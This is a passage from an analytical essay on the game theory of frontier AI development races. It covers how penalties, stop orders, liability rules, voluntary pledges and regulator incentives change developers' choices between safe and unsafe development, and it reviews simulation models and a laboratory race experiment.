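In the T = 4 game, T − R is 1 and P − S is 2, so the penalty falls between them. A company whose rival complies now gets 3 by complying and 2.5 by breaking the law. A company whose rival violates still does better by violating, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0. The law has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a company complies if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to comply.

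In the T = 5 game, T − R is 2 and P − S is 1. With the penalty, a company does better to comply if its rival breaks the law (0 against −0.5), but it still gains by breaking the law if its rival complies (3.5 against 3). The result is a game of chicken, in which each company would like to be the only violator.

A regulator would have to treat these two games differently, because news that most developers are complying encourages the rest to comply in the assurance game but tempts them to cheat in chicken. An expected penalty above 2, the higher of the two thresholds, would make compliance dominant in both games, so a regulator that was unsure which one it faced would need to aim for that.

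RAND's model, applied to companies instead of countries, suggests when T − R or P − S is likely to be larger. In the model, the first developer to accelerate creates all the danger. That danger discourages a company from breaking the law alone, but not from joining a race that has already started. The gain from breaking the law alone (T − R) is therefore smaller than the gain from breaking it when the other company already has (P − S), and a moderate penalty produces an assurance game. If the second developer to accelerate added more danger than the first, T − R would be larger and a moderate penalty would produce chicken.

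A company that is unsure about its rival needs to face an expected penalty greater than

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S),

where p is the chance that the rival complies. This is an average of the two thresholds, weighted by what the company believes. In the T = 4 game, 1.1 is enough for a company that is 90 percent confident in a single rival. If it has four such rivals, and one violator among them is enough to spoil restraint, the penalty has to exceed 1.34.

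### When a small penalty helps

An expected penalty of 0.5 is below both thresholds in either game, so if the companies play only once, both still break the law and each ends up 0.5 worse off. The penalties bring the government some money but don't make anyone safer.

The same penalty can be useful if the companies are already in an assurance game. With the payoffs used earlier for that game (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0), a company needed to be two-thirds confident that its rival would hold back before it was worth doing the same. An expected penalty of 0.5 lowers that threshold to one half.

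Small penalties also help when companies meet repeatedly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Skyrms describes, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, conditional cooperation holds only if the chance of another round is at least one half. If every defection carried an expected penalty of 0.5, a chance of one quarter would be enough. The penalty halves the immediate gain from cheating, from 1 to 0.5, so a weaker threat of losing future cooperation can deter it.

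A penalty may matter most for the developer that is least worried about AI. When winning the race was worth 10 and a disaster was worth −90, a developer that put the risk of disaster at 5 percent and a rival that put it at 20 percent both raced, because the optimist gained 5 by racing alone whatever the pessimist thought. An expected penalty of 6 would put them in an assurance game. The optimist would hold back if it were at least 78 percent confident that its rival would too, and the pessimist would need only 11 percent confidence. But 6 is more than half of what winning is worth. If the chance of punishment were one half, the fine would have to be 12, which is more than the whole prize.

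A large enough penalty works even if the companies do not want restraint, because the thresholds do not depend on whether R is greater than P. In a deadlock, where P is greater than R, the law would leave the companies worse off, giving them a reason to lobby against it.

### What weakens a penalty

Penalties deter less if they arrive late. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about prison, where the later years of a sentence weigh less with people who discount the future, and the same applies to fines. A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year treats a fine due in five years as if it were 38 percent smaller. In the T = 4 game, an expected penalty of 1.5 would count as only 0.93, and the companies would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Charging interest on the fine would solve this for most businesses, but it would do little to deter a developer that expected superintelligence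 to arrive before the fine was due.

Regulators' mistakes weaken a penalty. Clearing a guilty company lowers the expected penalty for breaking the law, and punishing an innocent one creates an expected penalty for obeying it. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis implies that the two effects add up. Suppose that regulators wrongly clear 20 percent of the violators they investigate and wrongly punish 10 percent of the innocent companies. The penalty then has 70 percent of its full effect, so a penalty of 1.5 deters only as much as an error-free penalty of 1.05. Mutual compliance is still an equilibrium in the T = 4 game, but each company now needs to be 95 percent confident that the other will comply, instead of 50 percent. Regulators could easily make such mistakes if they had to judge whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

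A company also cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it owes more than it can pay, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

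The way a law assigns liability can reduce this problem. Suppose a developer could spend $60 million on safety to cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The spending is worthwhile because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. But if the developer has only $4 billion to lose, the precaution lowers its own expected liability by just $40 million, so it would not take the precaution under strict liability, where it pays for any accident it causes. It would take the precaution under a negligence rule, where it pays only if it was careless, because spending the $60 million would remove its entire expected liability of $80 million.

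Polinsky and Shavell point out that a penalty for a dangerous act can be smaller than a penalty for the harm that results, since most dangerous acts do not end in disaster. The smaller penalty is easier to collect from a company with limited assets. A law that fines developers for skipping a test is therefore more practical than one that fines them only after a catastrophe, when there might be no court to impose the fine.

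A developer in a winner-take-all race could gain more by breaking a rule than it could pay in fines from its existing assets. If a developer worth $100 billion expects to gain $300 billion by breaking a rule, a fine equal to everything it owned beforehand would be too small even if punishment were certain. A fine that also took the $300 billion could deter it only if the chance of punishment were above 75 percent. In general, if the gain is G and the company's existing assets are A, the chance has to exceed G / (G + A). This assumes that the government could still collect from a company that had just won a decisive lead.

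Developers in third or fourth place may be the hardest to deter. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, they had the most reason to race while the leader was being careful. They may also have fewer assets for a court to take.

Shavell considers several remedies. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay in advance for the harm it might do, but if insurers cannot observe how careful the company is, it may take less care than it would without insurance. Requiring a minimum level of assets keeps out companies with too little to lose, but also excludes some that would have behaved well. Courts can make parent companies or shareholders pay. Regulators can require safety measures directly, and prosecutors can threaten individuals with prison, which could deter executives who are willing to risk the company's money.

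### Charging for a violation and preventing it

So far the penalty has been a cost that developers weigh against their gains. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished prices from sanctions. People pay a price for doing something the law permits, such as a charge for polluting a river, and suffer a sanction for doing something it forbids. A price makes people take account of the harm they cause but leaves the decision to them, whereas a sanction is meant to stop them.

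People also respond differently to prices and sanctions, according to *The Carrot and the Stick*, a 1985 review in *Regulation* magazine of Cooter's article. The cost of a priced activity rises gradually as people do more of it, so many adjust when the price changes. A sanction applies in full as soon as someone crosses the legal line and is usually more than enough to deter most people. Moving the line therefore affects more people than a moderate change in the penalty does.

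Cooter thought that officials should set a price if they can measure the harm from an activity but don't know how much of the activity is best, and use a sanction if they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm in each case. Frontier AI seems closer to the second case. A regulator can require a developer to test a model before using it, but would struggle to estimate the harm from one missed test. But if a fine is smaller than what a developer gains by breaking the rule, it works as a price even if the law calls it a sanction, because the developer can treat it as a cost of doing business.

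A stop order avoids this problem because it prevents the violator from getting what it wanted. Suppose that in the T = 4 game the government always stops a violator before it can benefit, and that the violator wastes 0.5 on the attempt. Each cell again lists A's payoff first.

| Stop order | B complies | B tries to violate |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 3, 2.5 |
| A tries to violate | 2.5, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |

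Compliance is now dominant, even though a violator loses only 0.5 and an expected fine of the same size changed nothing in this game. The stop order works because it removes T and S as possible outcomes, so no company can get ahead by violating, and one that complies cannot fall behind a rival that violates. A fine doesn't help a compliant company if its rival pays it and continues the violation.

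A large gain from defection remains a problem unless stop orders always work. When the gain is 100 and the government stops nine attempts out of ten, a violator can still expect to gain about 10. An added fine would have to outweigh only that 10 instead of the full 100, so fines and stop orders work better together than either does alone.

The order also has to cover the activity that produces the gain. A ban on releasing a model takes away the revenue from selling it, but the developer could still use the model internally to build the next one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests rules that would cover internal work. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside users. A milder version might reserve 70 percent for outside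 users and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else, with auditors inside each company to check. Companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions, so they would find it hard to hide other work there.

Stop orders have a serious disadvantage compared with fines, which a government can refund if it makes a mistake. After a mistaken stop order, it cannot give a company back the months it lost while its rivals moved ahead.

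### Law as a focal point

A law can also change behavior without any penalty. *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) argues that sanctions are necessary when people would otherwise gain by defecting whatever others do, but that some problems require only the right expectations. If a new country had no rule about which side of the road to use, the government could announce "drive on the right" and most drivers would obey without any threat, because each would expect the others to drive on the right and would want to do the same. The announcement would make driving on the right a focal point, an outcome that people choose because it stands out.

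An assurance game between developers works in a similar way, and a law that publicly named a pace for everyone would make restraint stand out. It could also settle details that companies might otherwise interpret differently, such as which tests count. In the T = 4 game, a penalty of 1.5 lowers the confidence each company needs to 50 percent, and publicity around the law might create that much confidence.

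*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) examines a version of this idea using a game of chicken. Volunteers played about nine rounds for small sums, each against a new anonymous partner. In some sessions, a spinner or a "leader" from the group recommended before each round which player should back down. Players tended to follow the recommendation, even though it favoured one of them and ignoring it carried no penalty. Leaders influenced players more than the spinner did only when the experimenters had chosen the leaders on merit.

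The recommendations in this experiment picked an equilibrium of chicken by giving the players different roles, which a law telling every developer to hold back does not do. In the T = 5 game with a penalty of 1.5, a company that believed all its rivals would obey the law would have a reason to break it. The focal effect is therefore much more promising in an assurance game than in chicken.

McAdams also limits the theory, since an announcement may not reassure people if a failed attempt to coordinate would be disastrous for them. Pilots might refuse to rely on an unenforced system for avoiding collisions, and take expensive precautions or stay on the ground instead. A developer that expected ruin if it fell behind would be in a similar position. If being the only one to show restraint gave it −10 instead of 0 in the T = 4 game, then even with the penalty of 1.5 it would need to be about 95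 percent confident that the other developer would show restraint too.

Payoffs also vary from person to person. Most drivers want to follow the rules of the road, but a few will take risks for a good parking space, and an unusually strong fighter may gain from a fight that others would avoid. McAdams concludes that the state still needs sanctions for these people. The same would apply to a developer that sees little danger in AI or thinks it can win outright.

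### A law that binds only some developers

A national law can punish only the companies within its reach. Suppose A is an American developer subject to such a law, B is a foreign rival not subject to it, and both start in the T = 4 prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does, so the T − R threshold no longer matters. A compares only S with P minus the expected penalty.

| Expected penalty on A | A's best move | A's payoff | B's payoff |
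|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Race | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | Race and risk the fine | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 | Comply | 0 | 4 |

The law makes A worse off at either penalty level. The smaller penalty costs A money without slowing anyone down, and the larger one gives B the best outcome in the game. American politicians and lobbyists often oppose regulation for this reason. A Lawfare article collected several examples, including Senator Ted Cruz's remark that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation". The article itself rejects the idea that America has to win a race whatever the consequences.

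The result depends on B's payoffs. If B is in an assurance game, with R = 4 and T = 3, it would rather hold back than race against a rival that is certain to comply. An expected penalty of 2.5 on A would then lead both to hold back, as long as B could see that the American government was enforcing the law. The domestic law would assure B that A will hold back, which a pledge by A might fail to do.

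Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue instead that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from them. Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill, meaning to train their own models on, and worse algorithms and models to steal. Suppose, for example, that a Chinese developer was progressing as fast as American companies and half of its progress came from copying them. If American companies halved their speed, the copied half of its progress would also halve, and the developer would slow by a quarter overall. It would still close the gap, but only half as fast as a developer that started at the same speed and copied nothing.

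This changes both sides' payoffs. A would lose less by falling behind, so a smaller penalty would be enough to make it comply. B would also gain less by racing alone. In the T = 4 game, if B had relied on copying so much that its payoff for racing alone dropped below 3, B would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Copying probably helps Chinese developers narrow the gap with American ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that distillation gives Chinese developers faster and larger gains than they could make independently, and that once one company has copied an American model, others can distill from the copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says China's strategy is to follow closely behind, using smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five.

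The reply works better for some laws than for others. A law that delayed the release of American models but not their development would make distillation harder and theft more attractive. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, arguing that because outsiders could not try the model, China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

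Better protection against copying would also weaken the reply. Anthropic has called for the United States to disrupt distillation and tighten controls on advanced chips in order to build a large lead by 2028. If that succeeded, an American slowdown would do less to slow China, although the larger lead would also give American companies more time to spend on safety. Even without better protection, the effect that Lifland and colleagues describe would fade as Chinese developers caught up, because they would have less left to copy.

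## Models of AI races with a regulator

The penalties discussed so far came from an authority that always enforced them. In practice, enforcement depends on whether rivals, journalists or officials think it is worth the effort, and several formal models include these people as players alongside the developers.

Most of these models use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy more successful players instead of working out their own best move. A typical simulation has 100 virtual developers, each with a fixed strategy, who meet in pairs and earn payoffs. Every so often, one developer compares its earnings with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. Now and then, a developer tries a strategy at random. The result is the share of time the population spends on each strategy. When two strategies compete, copying tends to favour the one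 that earns more against an opponent equally likely to use either. In the assurance game described earlier, where a company needed two-thirds confidence in its rival, copying would therefore usually end in mutual defection.

### Short and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets up the race that most of this work builds on. Two developers advance in rounds towards a prize. A safe developer moves one step per round and pays 1 for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and, in the main example, moves 1.5 steps. Each round, the two divide a market worth 4 in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they tie.

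An unsafe developer has a probability m of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round, it also has a probability q of being detected, in which case it loses that round's sales because nobody uses its product. Detection is the only regulation in the model, and it costs nothing to run.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the sales along the way, so the table leaves out the sales. Suppose the prize is worth 10,000 and is 100 steps away. The table gives average payoffs per round as multiples of what each of two safe developers would earn.

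| Outcome for one developer | Payoff | m = 20% | m = 50% | m = 70% | m = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe (R) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is unsafe alone (T) | 3(1 − m) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Both unsafe (P) | 1.5(1 − m) | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| It is safe alone (S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developers are in a deadlock at a risk of 20 percent and in a prisoner's dilemma at 50 percent. At 70 and 90 percent they are in an assurance game, but a developer needs to be 82 percent confident that its rival will develop safely when the risk is 70 percent, and only 18 percent confident when it is 90 percent. Copying leads to unsafe development at every risk level except 90 percent.

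If s is the speed of an unsafe developer, developers do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if the risk m is above 1 − 1/s, and copying leads to safety if m is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the "dilemma zone". They think regulation should push developers towards safety in a short race only when the risk is in this zone. With more developers, the zone extends to higher risks, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

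Detection hardly matters in the short race. An unsafe developer with a safe rival finishes in 67 rounds and earns about 160 from product sales. Even if it were caught in every round, it would lose only that 160 and still collect the prize of 10,000. Conditional cooperation worked in Skyrms's repeated game but fails here, because a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up.

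If the same prize is a million steps away, it adds only a hundredth of a point per round, so a developer's choice depends mainly on sales, and detection has a strong effect. With a disaster risk of 10 percent and a 60 percent chance of detection, a developer does better to be safe whatever its rival does. But two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones would earn 1.15 each even with monitoring. Without monitoring, both would become unsafe and earn 1.8. Han and colleagues find that regulation lowers welfare in this case, and they suggest that governments encourage risk-taking instead. They give similar advice for short races with a low risk of disaster, where two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each at a risk of 20 percent and two safe ones earn 1.

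These findings depend on the model's definition of welfare, which is the average payoff of the developers. A disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, although in an extension it also hurts the other developers. Nobody outside the race can lose anything, so the model cannot show that regulation would be bad for the public.

The low-risk result for short races also depends on averaging payoffs over rounds. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones, but they get it in two-thirds of the time, so their average per round is higher. Averaging makes sense for companies that go straight on to another race. For a single race to superintelligence, the total payoff seems more relevant, and by that measure two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones once the risk of disaster reaches 1 percent.

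Han, Santos and colleagues guessed in a later summary, *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, that an AI able to do everything humans do would probably take very long to build, which would make the race a long one. Frontier developers now seem closer to the short race, because what they hope to win is so much larger than what they earn from any one model. If so, a law that only threatens their current sales would have little effect.

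### Rivals who punish or reward

In a short race, a penalty has to affect who wins. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models races in which safe developers can punish or reward their rivals themselves. A punisher slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Both lose some of their own speed by doing so.

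The punishment can work even when it greatly slows the punisher. In one simulation, a punisher gave up all its speed to slow an unsafe rival from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. At a disaster risk of 75 percent, the population was unsafe 34 percent of the time. It was unsafe 90 percent of the time when developers could instead give rewards that slowed the giver by the same amount and sped up the recipient by as much as the punishment slowed its target. Rewards did better than punishments only when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient by much more.

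Neither rewards nor punishments between developers are stable, because safe developers can leave the rewarding or punishing to others. Developers that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them, so the rewarders soon die out. Punishers earn no more than other safe developers when nobody is misbehaving, so their numbers can drift down until unsafe developers return. A government agency could avoid this problem because it does not have to win a race.

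Punishment that slows the rival much more than the punisher has a different drawback. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 from an unsafe rival, its speed falls to 0.7 and the rival's to 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize. This makes developers play safe even when the risk is so low that they would earn more if all of them were unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards do not cause it, so they prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and punishments when it is clearly high. They also note that companies might slow competitors for bad reasons, such as to get ahead. A real developer that could win a race by reporting its rivals would have a motive to exaggerate.

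### Pledges with sanctions attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a third model, which lies between a pledge and a law. Two developers can agree to be safe before they race, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs and then breaks the agreement faces a sanction, but one that refuses to sign can be unsafe without being sanctioned.

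However, developers that keep their agreements act safely only with partners who also sign, so a developer that refuses to sign usually ends up in a race (P). One that signs and complies gets R, and one that signs and cheats gets T minus the penalty. At a disaster risk of 50 percent in the short race, these payoffs are 0.75, 1, and 1.5 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 0.5 makes it best to sign and comply. At a risk of 20 percent, refusing gives 1.2 and complying gives 1, so both developers refuse and nobody forces them to be safe. The simulations show the same pattern.

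This arrangement suits a prisoner's dilemma well, because the developers already want mutual restraint and the sanction only has to be at least as large as T − R, the gain from cheating on a partner that complies. In a deadlock it has no effect, because the developers don't sign. That outcome counts as a success in the model, but people outside the race might not see it as one.

The sanction can come from the other signatory, which again loses some of its own speed, or from an institution such as the European Union or the United Nations, whose costs the model leaves out. The sanction works better when it cuts a cheater's speed by 1 than by 0.5. The rules of the race suggest that this is because a cut of 0.5 only brings the cheater down to its partner's speed, so it keeps the small lead it gained before the sanction began, while a cut of 1 makes it lose.

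Han and colleagues study agreements between two developers and leave larger groups for later work. With five or six developers, one refusal could lead all the signatories to resume racing, or they could keep to the agreement and risk losing to the holdout. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes another voluntary scheme, which would use part of the race's profits to speed up safety research.

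### Which companies and activities a rule should cover

All these models treat a developer as a single company that controls the safety of its product. In practice, one company often trains a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a use such as medicine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines which of the two a government should regulate.

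The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then bargain over how to divide the revenue. Next, the developer brings the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist either raises it further or drops out. If the specialist drops out, neither company earns anything. Customers value safety, so revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so a large improvement costs less if the two share the work.

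Without regulation, and with revenue split equally, each company adds 0.25, which brings the final level to 0.5. Each company's profit is 3/16, from 0.25 in revenue minus about 0.06 in costs.

Now suppose that the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to 0.49, which is below its level without the rule. The developer can then contribute nothing to safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. If the split stays equal, the developer's payoff rises from 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist barely breaks even. The specialist has no reason to go beyond 0.49, so the rule makes the product slightly less safe.

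The loss can be much larger. If the companies split the revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a standard of 0.38 would reduce it by about a quarter. A lower standard would change nothing, and one above 0.5 would raise safety, mostly at the specialist's expense. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard on the specialist reduces safety however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

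Standards on both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.19. A promise would not achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 (0.31 instead of 0.25), leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer would expect this and invest less from the start. A law prevents the specialist from stopping short, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could be why some companies ask for regulation.

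The model gives a reason against laws that regulate only the uses of AI and not frontier developers. It is less informative about racing, because it has no rival developers and assumes that customers pay for safety. It also assumes that nobody breaks the rules, so it does not show how large a penalty would have to be.

A rule that covers the right companies can still regulate the wrong activity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. When they race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe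 would be about 4 percent.

Requiring every developer to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent. If one developer slowed down alone, its rivals would slow down too, but by less. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed. In the model, the audits can reduce risk but don't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by speeding up as it would without them.

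Another sanction is to make developers liable for a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which developers race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Private liability removes this region if it is at least twice the loss from the disaster. But no company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which makes this an extreme case of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

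### Regulators who may shirk

Enforcement takes money and effort, so a regulator may decide against it. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models developers, users, journalists and regulators as acting in their own interests. A regulator spends resources to monitor developers and more to punish one. It is rewarded for catching an unsafe developer, but it also benefits when people use AI, for example through taxes on sales.

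The regulator's behaviour depends on whom the journalists investigate. If they report accurately on developers and users listen, unsafe products don't sell, so developers have a reason to be safe. But the regulator gains nothing by monitoring them, since it gets the same tax revenue either way. If journalists investigate the regulator instead, and users buy AI only when it is doing its job, the regulator monitors developers as long as the benefit from sales is greater than the cost of monitoring. Developers then comply if the punishment is larger than the cost of being safe. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that has no journalists. Regulators do their job if users can see their past record and act on it, and if regulating is not too expensive.

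*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) proposes that journalists might also replace the regulator. If every user follows a source that is right 90 percent of the time, a developer does better by being safe when safety costs less than 80 percent of what a customer is worth. If the source is right only 60 percent of the time, that limit falls to 20 percent. However, users have to pay for good reporting, and once most products are safe, they can save money by trusting every developer. Developers can then be unsafe again without losing those users.

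Users are a weak check on frontier developers. They can refuse a bad product, but they cannot easily judge the risk of a catastrophe, and they have no say over a model that a company uses only internally. A regulator that depended on users' approval might work hard on the faults they notice and neglect the others.

When a regulator can shirk, a larger fine can also lead to fewer audits rather than fewer violations. Suppose that a developer gains 1 by breaking a rule, and that an audit costs the regulator 1 and brings it 5 if it catches a violation. In equilibrium, the developer breaks the rule 20 percent of the time. If it did so less often, audits would not be worth their cost and the regulator would stop auditing. With a fine of 4, the regulator audits 25 percent of the time, which is just enough to make the developer indifferent between breaking the rule and complying. If the government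 doubles the fine to 8, the regulator audits half as often and the developer still breaks the rule 20 percent of the time.

Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites experiments in which higher punishments reduced inspections, although offenders responded more than the theory predicts. So larger fines probably deter somewhat even when inspectors can inspect less often in response, but not as much as they would if q were fixed.

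The paradox disappears if the regulator has to commit to an audit rate in advance, because a larger fine then raises the expected penalty in full. Rewarding the regulator more for catching violations also helps. If each catch brought it 10 instead of 5, the developer would break the rule only 10 percent of the time. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), regulators become less active as the cost of regulating rises, but the prospect of losing their reputation leads them to act again.

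The type of reward also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) considers a market of private regulators, where some invest in the tools and staff to detect unsafe work and others detect almost nothing. The government has to base payment on what it can learn about the quality of their work, because a flat sum for each company overseen would pay careless regulators as much as careful ones, even though the careless ones have lower costs.

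### Models with chosen numbers

None of these simulations uses measured values. Han and colleagues chose a market of 4, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5, and their later papers kept these values, as did *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players. Because these studies share the same values, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Gan's figures are also illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the race takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of competition in Gan's model can explain why developers would race as hard as the model assumes.

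The results can change a great deal depending on how sensitive copying is to differences in earnings. In one of Han and colleagues' simulations of punishment, developers were unsafe 26 percent of the time. Making copying ten times as sensitive raised the figure to 72 percent, with every payoff unchanged. There is no obvious way to choose the right sensitivity for frontier AI, where a handful of companies plan years ahead instead of imitating one another at random. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) calls for combining such models with experiments and field data.

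The simulations are more useful for showing how a policy could fail than for predicting how often it will. The arguments about weak standards and shirking regulators follow from the order of moves and the incentives, so a reader can check them without trusting any simulation. The thresholds for regulation are much less reliable. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If skipping safety work makes a developer 50 percent faster, the short race is a deadlock, and Han and colleagues would advise against regulating it. If the gain in speed is only 10 percent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and they would recommend regulation. A government would have to know both the risk and the gain in speed to tell these cases apart, and they concede that it usually has data on neither early in a technology's development.

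## Laboratory experiments on racing and on small fines

Experimenters can have people play similar games instead of simulating developers, pay them according to the results, and count how often they hold back. One recent experiment is set up as an AI race. Most of the evidence on fines and punishment is older, and much of it comes from games in which people decide how much to give to a shared fund.

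### An AI race between paired players

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which pairs of online participants played rival technology companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. As in the earlier race model by Han and colleagues, a safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

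Unsafe moves carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had made unsafe moves in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Each round on its own is a deadlock, because two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones, but the setback changes the game over the whole race. The table gives average totals for players who make the same choice in every round.

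| Outcome for one player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe (R) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe alone (T) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both unsafe (P) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe alone (S) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The race is still a deadlock at 10 percent, but it is an assurance game at 60 and 90 percent. At 60 percent, safety is the better choice only if a player is at least 68 percent confident that the other will be safe. At 90 percent, 3 percent confidence is enough.

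Players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which makes complete restraint harder to sustain. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can be unsafe once and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one unsafe move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. In the researchers' own simulation, which allowed for strategies that copy the rival's last move, play still shifted from almost entirely unsafe at a maximum of 60 percent to almost entirely safe at 90 percent.

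People did not behave like this. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished. Before collecting data, they preregistered the prediction that players would make more safe moves at 90 percent than at 60. From the second round on, players in both groups made unsafe moves 56 percent of the time. Players who chose riskier gambles in a separate task were also no more likely to be unsafe in the race, contrary to the other preregistered prediction. The simulation came close to the human results only when the researchers had its players copy one another almost regardless of earnings.

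The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and its players were unsafe 64 percent of the time. In a simple comparison, the difference was statistically significant, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

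The remaining findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the preregistered predictions had failed. The clearest is that the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high when the rival's last move had been unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the estimate was smaller and just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, stopping one developer's violation could also prevent unsafe replies from its rivals.

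The finding in the paper's title, that laggards take more risks, is less secure. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with players slightly more likely to be unsafe again if they were ahead. It is plausible that laggards take more risks, and Roussel and colleagues' model predicts it, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

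### Private risk compared with a penalty

The setback resembles an expected penalty because it combines a probability with a loss. Setbacks aside, a player who is always unsafe earns 62.6 points more than one who is always safe, whatever the rival does. With a maximum of 60 percent, the unsafe player loses an average of 73 points to setbacks against a safe rival and 41 against an unsafe one. With a maximum of 90 percent, the losses are 109 and 61. Playing safe therefore earns more against a safe rival in both groups, and at 90 percent it earns almost as much as playing unsafe against an unsafe rival. By the deterrence condition, players who were unsure about their rivals should have been much more careful at 90 percent than at 60.

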